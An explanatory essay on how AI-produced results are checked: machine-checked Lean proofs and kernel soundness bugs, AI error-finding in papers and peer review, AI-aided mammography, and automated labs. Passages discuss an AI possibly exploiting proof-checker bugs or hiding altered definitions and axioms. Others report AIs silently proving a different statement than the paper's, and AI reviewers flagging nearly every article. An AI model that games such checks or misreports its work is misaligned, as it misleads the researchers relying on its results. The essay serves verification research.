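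A theorem's statement can also be too long to check at a glance. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. By Buzzard's count, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and when he wrote he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He considered the proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right. If a mistake in a definition had dropped one group from the list, the classification would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But this argument works only for mistakes that make the theorem false. A definition loose enough to let every group onto the list would make the theorem trivially true, so a proof wouldn't rule out that mistake.

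Sometimes the theorem formalized in code isn't the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" next to a famous conjecture could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

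The Riemann hypothesis was a much better case. Its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and in number theory had gone over it before there was any proof to fit it to. In words, it is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean makes every function return something everywhere, so the statement sets that point aside.)

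Deriving a consequence of the theorem is another way to check what the theorem means. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than 1.78 × n × ln(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.78 is a rounded constant. Andrew Sutherland of MIT combined Alpöge's proof with a separate formal version of Robin's theorem and got a machine-checked proof of the inequality, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report.

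Anyone can check the inequality for a particular number. The divisors of 5040 add up to 19,344, about a hundred over the limit, which is why the claim covers only numbers above 5040. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit there is about 39,877. Examples can't prove the inequality, but its statement doesn't mention the zeta function. If Mathlib's definition of that function were subtly wrong, it would be unlikely to fit with a theorem that somebody else had formalized separately.

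### Does the code prove it?

Compiling the code mostly required powerful hardware. When Anthropic sent Buzzard its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, since code written by an AI could in theory delete his files. The Riemann proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Within a day dozens of people had compiled it, and their copies of Lean had all produced the same raw proof file.

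But code can compile and still prove the wrong thing. 新智元 describes Buzzard's worry that a changed definition or an added axiom, somewhere in millions of lines, could make a false proof look sound. Suppose one line redefined "zero" so that no number qualified. The final theorem would still appear to say that every non-trivial zero lies on the line, but it would be true only because there were no zeros. Adding an axiom is a cruder method. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then deduce it.

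Nobody could rule this out by reading 17 million lines, so someone in the Lean community wrote a short separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools then compared that statement, including everything it depends on, with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code, and both showed that they were identical. According to Lean's package registry, one of these tools, comparator, succeeds only if the proof establishes the same statement as the separate file, uses only axioms on an approved list, and passes Lean's kernel. According to 新智元, the release's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

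The guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, nothing in the code escapes the sandbox and the kernel is correct. In the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to be incorrect.

### When the kernel is wrong

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, written with AI help, that Lean had accepted, but the disproof was wrong. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of "False", the statement that is never true. A kernel that accepts a proof of "False" can be made to accept a proof of any statement, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

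De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When someone defined a certain kind of nested data type, the kernel built a helper type, and some parts of the definition could drop out of the helper type before the kernel had checked them. The kernel could therefore accept a definition with a nonsensical part. Lean's outer layers would normally have caught the problem, so the bug could be exploited only by passing the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura's team pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

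The false proof had also passed nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. This confirmed an old doubt for Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades. He writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. If he is right, storing enormous proofs so that other programs can recheck them has so far taken a lot of effort and brought no benefit.

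De Moura answers that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs. nanoda checked the ingredient that Lean's kernel skipped, but it failed to check something else, and the proof exploited both gaps. Bailey's project had fixed the nanoda bug by then, but Kumar's proof had passed a week-old version. The up-to-date version would apparently have rejected it. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. The number of checkers that accept a proof therefore matters less than how independently people wrote them.

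An AI system might look for such a bug deliberately, since cheating could be easier than proving a hard theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to. But AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that summer people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug outside the kernel that Trail of Bits came across while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It was in a function that cuts up text, and it made Lean display check marks beside an absurdly short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, which is a good reason to rely on its result rather than on the displayed check marks.

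Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded to the kernel bugs by having Claude write a new checker, con-leche, along with a proof that it is consistent. Roughly, whatever con-leche accepts has a counterpart in ordinary set theory, so if set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche can't accept a proof of "False". De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a second checker, con-ron, written in the language Rust, and used another tool to prove that con-ron follows the same procedure. A bug in the software that runs one checker is unlikely to exist in the software that runs the other.

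All this was in place a few weeks before the Riemann proof appeared. The checkers worked from the 61.6-gigabyte exported file, which contained only logical steps, so no hidden program could run. nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. con-leche checked 1.468 million declarations in three and a quarter minutes and rejected none. Lean's official kernel, con-ron, lean4lean and others also accepted the proof.

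Claude was involved in both the proof and its checking. It helped write the proof, it wrote con-leche, and Sutherland's verification page notes that he ran the checks with Claude Code. Lean's official kernel also checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so that assurance isn't wholly independent of Lean. But people wrote the official kernel and nanoda long before this proof existed, and anyone with a big enough computer can download the same file and run them on it without Claude's help. Several of the checking programs were written separately, in different languages, so a mistake in the proof is much less likely to get past all of them than a gap is to get past nine careful readers.

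*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a bet that within a year somebody will publish an AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to find. The bet covers subtly wrong statements as well as bugs in Lean. Including wrong statements seems right, because comparator can show that two statements match but not that either means what people think it means.

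### The generalized hypothesis

This also explains why the community certified less than Alpöge had announced. His release includes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that help describe the primes in sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15. 澎湃科技's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) noted on 22 November that the certification applied to the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and that the full generalized version had not yet gone through the same process.

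The checkers had accepted the entire file, so the generalized theorems follow from the definitions in it, but this left open whether their statements are the right ones. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, while the three about L-functions come from the release itself. Two of these concern only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Without that condition the statements would be false, because some L-functions have a column of genuine zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

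The statements total only about twenty lines, though, so a number theorist who knows Lean could check them far more easily than the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's theorem. In November, the generalized version had not yet had the years of attention from other people that Mathlib's statement had received.

### True, but not yet understood

Lean certified the proof long before anyone could explain the argument. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) collected mathematicians' first reactions. Sutherland, who had compiled the code himself, called the result "an historic moment". Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Aaronson expected the proof to stand, since a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is, but wrote that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines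 of Lean." He thought distilling the ideas would take years.

Tao compared three results announced that day by how far people had digested them. One, about equations for the flow of an ideal fluid, had a readable proof. Another, about the Navier–Stokes equations for real fluids, had a readable but incomplete proof. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean. 新智元 reports that Tao took some comfort in there being at least one human author to talk to.

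The Jacobian counterexample shows what digestion looks like. At first, anyone could confirm the formula, but nobody could say why it worked. A day later, Tao explained it in a post using the multiplication of polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, and any of them can be the linear part, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. This gives three ways to split the cubic, provided there is a rule for sharing constant multiples between the parts. Without that rule, there would be infinitely many ways. Three inputs therefore give the same output, which is why the counterexample sends three points to the same place.

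Near any one of those inputs, however, a slight change in the cubic changes its factors only slightly, so it stays clear which of them was the linear one. The map is therefore reversible near each input but not overall, which is what the conjecture ruled out.

One difficulty remains, because these pairs of polynomials form a curved space and the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Polynomial changes of variable can flatten a suitable three-dimensional slice of the curved space. Tao can verify this by calculation, but he admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. This leaves a little unexplained, though far less than the bare formula does.

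An explanation gives mathematicians ideas they can reuse, though this one did not make the counterexample any more certain. A mathematician who knows that the example comes from splitting cubics can ask what happens with polynomials of higher degree, which would be hard to do from the formula alone. Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, two other mathematicians whom Torres mentions, were already discussing what the new ideas in the Riemann proof might make possible in number theory, but someone has to extract those ideas from the proof before others can use them.

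Some mathematicians put reliability before understanding. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and unparalleled reliability. Reading never gave as much certainty about very long proofs as people like to think. In 1998, Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on huge computer calculations, and after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales then led the project that proved the conjecture formally.

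The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, hasn't changed its rules for proofs checked in Lean. 澎湃科技 reported that the institute still listed the problem as unsolved, because a solution has to be formally published and then stand up to at least two years of scrutiny. The listing reflects the rules for awarding the prize and isn't evidence that anything is wrong with the proof.

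An AI can write a readable paper to explain a result and a Lean proof to make it certain, but the two may not match, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it usually aims for a proof that compiles. If a step in the paper is vague or mistaken, the AI can get there by proving something slightly different. The theorem is then true, but the Lean check doesn't verify the paper's argument. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the Lean proof that came with it.

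They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, in general, is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so two careful people can still agree on what a particular paragraph means. In practice, a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's theorem is true can look at the Lean statement and its checks, but a reader who learns the argument from the paper may be learning one that no machine has checked.

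Alpöge avoided the problem by not publishing a written proof. Anyone who writes one will face it, because the certificate for the 17 million lines won't show that their explanation is correct.

### Errors in written proofs

AI systems also report errors in proofs they didn't write, and some of these reports are much easier to judge than others. A reader can check a reported sign error by redoing the line, and one counterexample is enough to confirm that an intermediate claim is false. Reports that a step doesn't follow are the hardest to judge, because the author may have had a good reason and left it out. The checker has to understand the argument well enough to know whether the step can be justified.

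By the time Buzzard wrote about OpenAI's October release, three of its papers had been withdrawn because of a sign error. None of the three had come with Lean code. Buzzard doesn't say whether a person or an AI noticed the error. The theorems in the withdrawn papers may still be true, since a true theorem can have a faulty proof.

In November, people using AI models reported problems in a proposed proof written without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo tries to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had meant to wait another year before making it public. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that "several people have contacted me to report problems in the proposed ..." which they had found with the help of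 different AI models.

Torres's account, from three days later, doesn't include a reply from Masullo or a verdict from Conrad. Several people using different models all found problems, which is some evidence that the problems are real. But different models can misread a passage in the same way, and Vakil doesn't say in the note whether these people found the same problems. To settle the matter, somebody has to check each reported problem against the relevant page and find out whether Masullo can repair it. That could take much longer than eight hours.

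Alpöge's proof can't settle whether Masullo's argument is valid either. If the generalized hypothesis is true, Masullo's conclusion is right, but his argument could still fail on page 12. A counterexample is more decisive. The map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions shows that any claimed proof of it in those dimensions contains a mistake, even if nobody has read that proof in decades, but it doesn't show where the mistake is.

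Authors can now look for such mistakes before anyone else does. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model. If the attempt succeeds and the Lean statement matches the theorem, the theorem is true. But Bastounis and colleagues warn that the AI may have fixed a bad step without reporting it, so an author who also wants the paper's proof to be correct has to find out where the Lean proof differs from it. If the attempt fails, the paper may have a real gap, or the AI may have been unable to follow the argument.

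## How can an AI's scientific finding be checked against nature?

Anyone who doubts a Lean proof can rerun the checker and get the same answer, but scientists rarely have a check like that. If an AI system suggests that a drug treats leukaemia, testing it on cells takes weeks and testing it on patients takes years. Results also vary by chance, so tests will sometimes make a useless drug look effective or fail to show that a useful one works. Even a clear result can have several explanations. If the drug kills leukaemia cells in a dish, it may work the way the system predicted, or it may be toxic to cells in general.

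Some findings about science avoid most of these problems, because they concern what a paper says and not what nature does.

### Errors that anyone can confirm

Chemists usually report the mass they measured for a compound next to the mass they calculated from its formula, and anybody with a table of atomic masses can redo the calculation. Mathias Christmann, a chemist in Berlin, used AI language models to help him write a program that checked mass measurements in more than 3,000 papers from one leading journal. Only 40% of the papers had no errors in them, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025). Nobody has to trust the language models about this, because a sceptic can check a disputed sum with a calculator. (A wrong mass doesn't show that the chemist made the wrong compound. It may be a typing mistake.)

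Confirming that a cited article doesn't exist is almost as easy. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how researchers at Columbia University looked for such references in 2.5 million papers. Their system compared each reference with the official record for its identifier, filtered out likely false alarms, and searched four databases for the rest. By their count, one paper in 277 from early 2026 had at least one fabricated reference. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, objected that the team had tested the method on 500 records but left out many details of how it worked. Her objection is a good reason to doubt the total, but it matters less in any single case, because an accused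 author can refute the charge by producing the article.

In machine learning, the experiment is often a program, so a checker can rerun it. In July 2026 an American company had AI agents try this on the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading conference. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that 92 of the papers made at least five checkable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of those papers, and at least 80% in only eight.

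One of the failures reveals a clear error. A paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure was 6.31% in the model its authors released. Other failures are harder to interpret. Some papers' code lacked important files or needed outdated software, and four papers relied on AI models that their makers had since withdrawn. The agents could also have made mistakes. A failed rerun therefore doesn't show that the result is false, let alone that anybody cheated.

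Tools help AI reviewers most with checkable errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints on astrophysics and machine learning, then ran twelve AI reviewers on them. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code, which can run calculations, caught more mathematical and numerical errors than a single call to Claude did. A system required to fetch and read the cited papers caught by far the most citation errors.

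### How many of the reported errors are real?

Several groups have measured the precision and recall of AI reviewers, but they disagree about what counts as a real error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of published papers whose authors had admitted a mistake. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tried a newer system on some of SPOT's mathematical errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers. The last row of the table comes from a test led by Ruslan Rust on clinical studies, described in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в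 клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026).

| Source | Who decided what was an error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | The papers' own authors | 21.1% of 91 errors (best model) | 6.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | The papers' own authors | 89.7% of 29 errors | Not given |
| Bianchi and colleagues | The researchers themselves | 60% of 90 planted errors | 83.2% of 316 reports |
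| Litvak | The researcher who planted them | 71% of 100 errors (best system) | Not measured |
| Гоменюк | A fixed answer key | 53% to 99%, depending on the model | Not given |

The precision figures of 6.1% and 83.2% measure different things. In SPOT, a reported error counts as correct only if it matches one that the paper's authors had acknowledged. If a paper had one acknowledged error and ten real but trivial slips, a model that found all eleven would get a precision of 9%. Son and colleagues think this rarely happened. They had experts review the models' reports on two of the papers, and the experts found only one real unlisted error, a wrong unit. Two papers are too few to settle the question, but the experts' notes show how badly the models of early 2025 could misread a paper.

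OpenAI's o3 reported a contradiction in a chemistry paper that gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 but used 0.2, in the same units, in all its recipes. But the first figure was the concentration in the final mixture, and the second was the concentration of the acid before the chemists added it. Checking even this seemingly simple arithmetic error required knowing what the numbers referred to.

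AI reviewers have improved a lot since then. Jayaram and colleagues' system divides a paper into parts, spends more computation on the harder ones and checks the combined report with a web search. It found 26 of 29 errors in equations and proofs, while a single call to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. They compare these results with the old record of 21.1%, but this comparison exaggerates the progress. The old record covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, on which o3 scored zero. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found about 63% of errors given four attempts. The new test's grader was also more lenient, accepting differently worded descriptions of the same error.

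Google also offered the system to authors who were about to submit papers to ICML or to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said it had found a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Of the 124 STOC authors who answered, 12% said the same. These reports are fairly credible, because admitting an error meant extra work just before a deadline. However, only 65% of the ICML authors and 56% of the STOC authors said that the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and one of the most common complaints was that the system had falsely claimed a proof was wrong.

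Bianchi and colleagues used one copy of GPT-5 to list objective mistakes and another to remove false alarms. The system reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. To measure precision, the researchers divided 60 papers among themselves, judged all 316 reports and confirmed 263. They were grading their own tool, and they had picked only papers with at least one apparently serious mistake, so this precision may not hold for the other papers. 程 wrote in a headline that 99.2% of top papers have problems, which counts every report as a confirmed error. With nearly five reports per paper, most of the papers probably contain a real mistake, but usually a minor one. People rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious and the AI system rated 76 that way, but they agreed on only 62.

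### Reviewers that object to everything

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall in the table, finding 99% of the methodological errors in clinical studies, such as biased assignment of patients to groups. Human reviewers had found about 27%. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, decided whether each review had named an error on the answer key. This is easier than judging whether a study is sound, but it would be better if people, or models from another company, had checked some of the grades. A bigger problem is that recall alone can't show whether a reviewer is good, because one that complained about every feature of every study would find 100% of the errors.

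Some AI reviewers object to nearly every article. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) includes a test in which three openly available models had to judge whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. An objection from such a model is hardly evidence that a particular article contains an error.

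*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer on statistical scripts. AI reviewers caught the planted flaws almost every time but also objected to 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. If one script in ten were flawed, even a reviewer with the 17% rate would raise about three false alarms for every two flaws it caught.

AI reviewers also find it hard to notice missing information. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and all the systems together caught 93. In the other seven cases, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of adding a mistake. Additional records can help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that an AI auditor of machine-written research found far more problems when it had the code and logs than when it had only the paper. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems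 in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes an assessment of 135 AI-written papers, in which 114 had integrity defects that a check of the final manuscript might not reveal.

### When the method is in dispute

In November 2026 a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The audit had screened about 50,000 papers only for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers. Durrett (2026, *In defense of astrophysics*) passed a few of the claims to Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who knew the papers.

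The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper about simulated galaxies. The paper compared the amounts of heavy elements in its galaxies with what astronomers observe. Astronomers can't measure those amounts directly, so they infer them from a galaxy's light using a formula called a calibration, and different calibrations give different answers. Claude objected that the simulations matched the observations only if one mixed calibrations. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it, so he didn't consider it an error. He added that Claude's correction relied heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because each one is uncertain.

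To settle this, a reader has to know which calibrations astronomers trust and why, rather than do a calculation. If specialists disagreed about the calibrations, someone would need better measurements of real galaxies. Torrey is a credible judge because, as Durrett mentions, he co-wrote one of the papers that criticise the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious motive to defend it. But he looked at only a few of the 872, too few to estimate the precision of the whole list.

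### Checking a suspicious mammogram

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how to check an AI's finding against nature. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as usual. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. The trial compares radiologists with and without the system's help, so it can't show how accurate the system would be by itself.

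When a mammogram looks suspicious, radiologists call the woman back for more tests. If the suspicion remains, a doctor takes a small sample of tissue with a needle (a biopsy), and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The needle can miss a tumour, and pathologists can disagree about borderline samples. But a biopsy is much better evidence than another look at the same image, because the pathologist examines the tissue itself.

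Most suspicions turn out to be false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists called back 2.2% of the women in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, and found cancer in 6.1 and 5.1 per thousand women screened. In both groups, just over a quarter of the women called back had cancer. That would be poor precision for bug reports, but doctors accept it because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

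Doctors can't take a biopsy from every woman whose mammogram looks normal, so they have to wait to find out what the screening missed. An *interval cancer* is one that is found after a negative screening, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. In the trial there were 1.55 of these per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which is 12% fewer with AI.

That difference, about 82 women against 93, wasn't statistically significant. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was more than 20% worse than ordinary screening, and the results showed that it wasn't.

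### Where the 80.5% comes from

Newspapers quoted the figure for *sensitivity*, the medical name for recall. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a significant difference. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Nobody knows how many cancers the women had, so the calculation uses the cancers that were eventually found. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a panel of cancer experts reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to 7.95 and 6.76. Dividing 6.4 by 7.95 gives 80.5%, and dividing 5.0 by 6.76 gives 74%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

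So the sensitivity rose mainly because screening found more cancers, not because fewer appeared afterwards. Even with as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%.

Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* lists three reasons why a cancer might escape screening: it grew so fast that it wasn't there yet when the woman was screened, mammography couldn't show it, or the radiologist overlooked it. Only the last is clearly the radiologist's mistake. To separate these cases, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two experienced radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. The radiologists classed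 each image as a true negative, as showing minimal signs, or as a false negative. This is sensible, but radiologists who know that a cancer appeared may see signs they would have missed in routine screening.

Other misses are never counted, because a slow tumour that radiologists overlook may cause no symptoms until the next screening finds it, and it then counts as a success for that screening. Following women for longer uncovers more of these cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran a Google system on 115,973 old British mammograms and followed the women's records for 39 months. The system's sensitivity was 54%, against 44% for the first radiologist. The British study counted cancers over a longer period than the Swedish one, so its lower figure doesn't show that Google's system is much worse than the Swedish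 system. Google's system also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but nobody acted on its warnings, so we can't tell how many of those women would have had an earlier diagnosis.

### Would the cancer have caused harm?

A biopsy can show that a woman has cancer, but not whether the cancer would ever have made her ill. Some tumours grow so slowly that she would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding such a tumour is called *overdiagnosis*, and it harms her because she has surgery or other treatment she didn't need. The pathologist sees only what the cells look like now, and once the surgeon removes the tumour, nobody can find out what it would have done.

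This differs from a false alarm because the AI correctly flagged the image as suspicious and the pathologist correctly identified the tissue as cancer. Even so, the finding may have been bad for the patient.

The expert panel argues that detecting the extra cancers in the Swedish trial was a real benefit, because most were small, invasive cancers that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers have grown into the surrounding tissue and are generally more dangerous than in-situ cancers, which haven't. In-situ cancers account for much of the worry about overdiagnosis. Gommers and colleagues found that AI support improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which supports the panel's argument. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although these numbers are small.

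But some invasive cancers also grow slowly, and a small tumour that hasn't spread could be either a dangerous cancer caught early or a harmless one. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per thousand. The remaining 1.2 could be cancers that ordinary screening would have caught a round or two later, or cancers that would never have caused harm.

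Only longer follow-up can distinguish these explanations. If ordinary screening finds the same cancers later, the ordinary-screening group should gradually catch up in total diagnoses. If earlier detection saves lives, the AI group should eventually have fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths. If the extra cancers were harmless, the ordinary-screening group would never catch up, and the AI group would have had more treatment for no benefit. Comparing the groups still can't show whether a particular woman was overdiagnosed.

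### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

In the Swedish trial, the AI system made thousands of small claims of the same kind, so much of the checking could be statistical. A new scientific hypothesis is usually a single claim that needs its own experiment.

Google's Co-Scientist is a team of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on biomedical questions, including which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Human experts chose five of the 30 highest-ranked proposals for laboratory tests, and three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells. In a similar test on liver fibrosis, experts chose three of 15 proposals, and two of the three reduced the scarring process without being toxic to cells in general.

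These are good results, but three out of five isn't the system's precision, because the experts chose the proposals they found most promising and nobody knows how the other 25 would have done. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) presents the system as a partner for researchers, and the experiment tested that partnership. Measuring the AI's contribution would also require testing drugs that the same experts had chosen without its help, preferably without the laboratory staff knowing which were which.

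Many substances that kill cancer cells in a laboratory would harm the patient or never reach the tumour. Clinical Laboratory International (2026), a trade magazine, covers both Co-Scientist and Robin, another system, which proposed a treatment for an eye disease. It accurately describes the support for both as preliminary laboratory experiments. A cell test can rule out some bad proposals and show that others deserve a more expensive test, but it can't show that a drug works.

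The laboratory results are still much better evidence than the earlier ratings, because experts and a model can agree that an idea is exciting without knowing whether it is true. In its first account of the system, Google Research reported that a small group of experts judged the system's proposals more novel and promising than those of other models, and that the system's own tournament scores seemed to match the experts' judgments.

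Another of Co-Scientist's tests needed no new experiment. The system was asked how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. A human team had already reached the same hypothesis as the system and tested it, but hadn't yet published the result. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) says that experiments have since demonstrated the system's hypothesis, but the team had done them beforehand. This makes the test a fairly good check, because the researchers couldn't bend a finished experiment to fit the AI's answer, and the AI couldn't have copied the answer from their unpublished paper, though it may have found strong hints in their earlier ones. The result shows that the system can produce a correct hypothesis, but a single question can't show how often it does.

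When a test like this fails, the hypothesis may still be right. The dose may have been too low or the cells unsuitable. A scientist who believes in the idea can nearly always find a reason to try again, so someone has to decide when to stop.

### The A-Lab dispute

Automating the experiment as well would save time, but someone would then have to check the automated experiment. Chemists argued about this after *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab in November 2023. Software chose recipes for compounds that computers had predicted to be stable, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software decided whether the result was the intended compound. Chemistry World summarises the original claim as 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

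The software based its decisions on X-ray diffraction. When X-rays hit a crystal, they scatter strongly at certain angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. If the measured peaks match the pattern calculated for the target, the powder probably contains the target. But different arrangements can give very similar patterns. If two kinds of atom scatter X-rays almost equally, for example, swapping some of them barely changes the peaks, so a compound that chemists already know can look like a new one. The peaks of several compounds in one powder can also overlap.

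Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, said that the paper had "very serious problems", and began a fuller analysis with Leslie Schoop of Princeton. They accepted that the robots had made powders, but doubted that the software had identified them correctly and that the compounds were new. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the work but conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the samples, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

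The journal has since published a correction that narrows the A-Lab's claim. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers then assessed this work. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They removed one further compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They also say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title no longer calls the materials novel.

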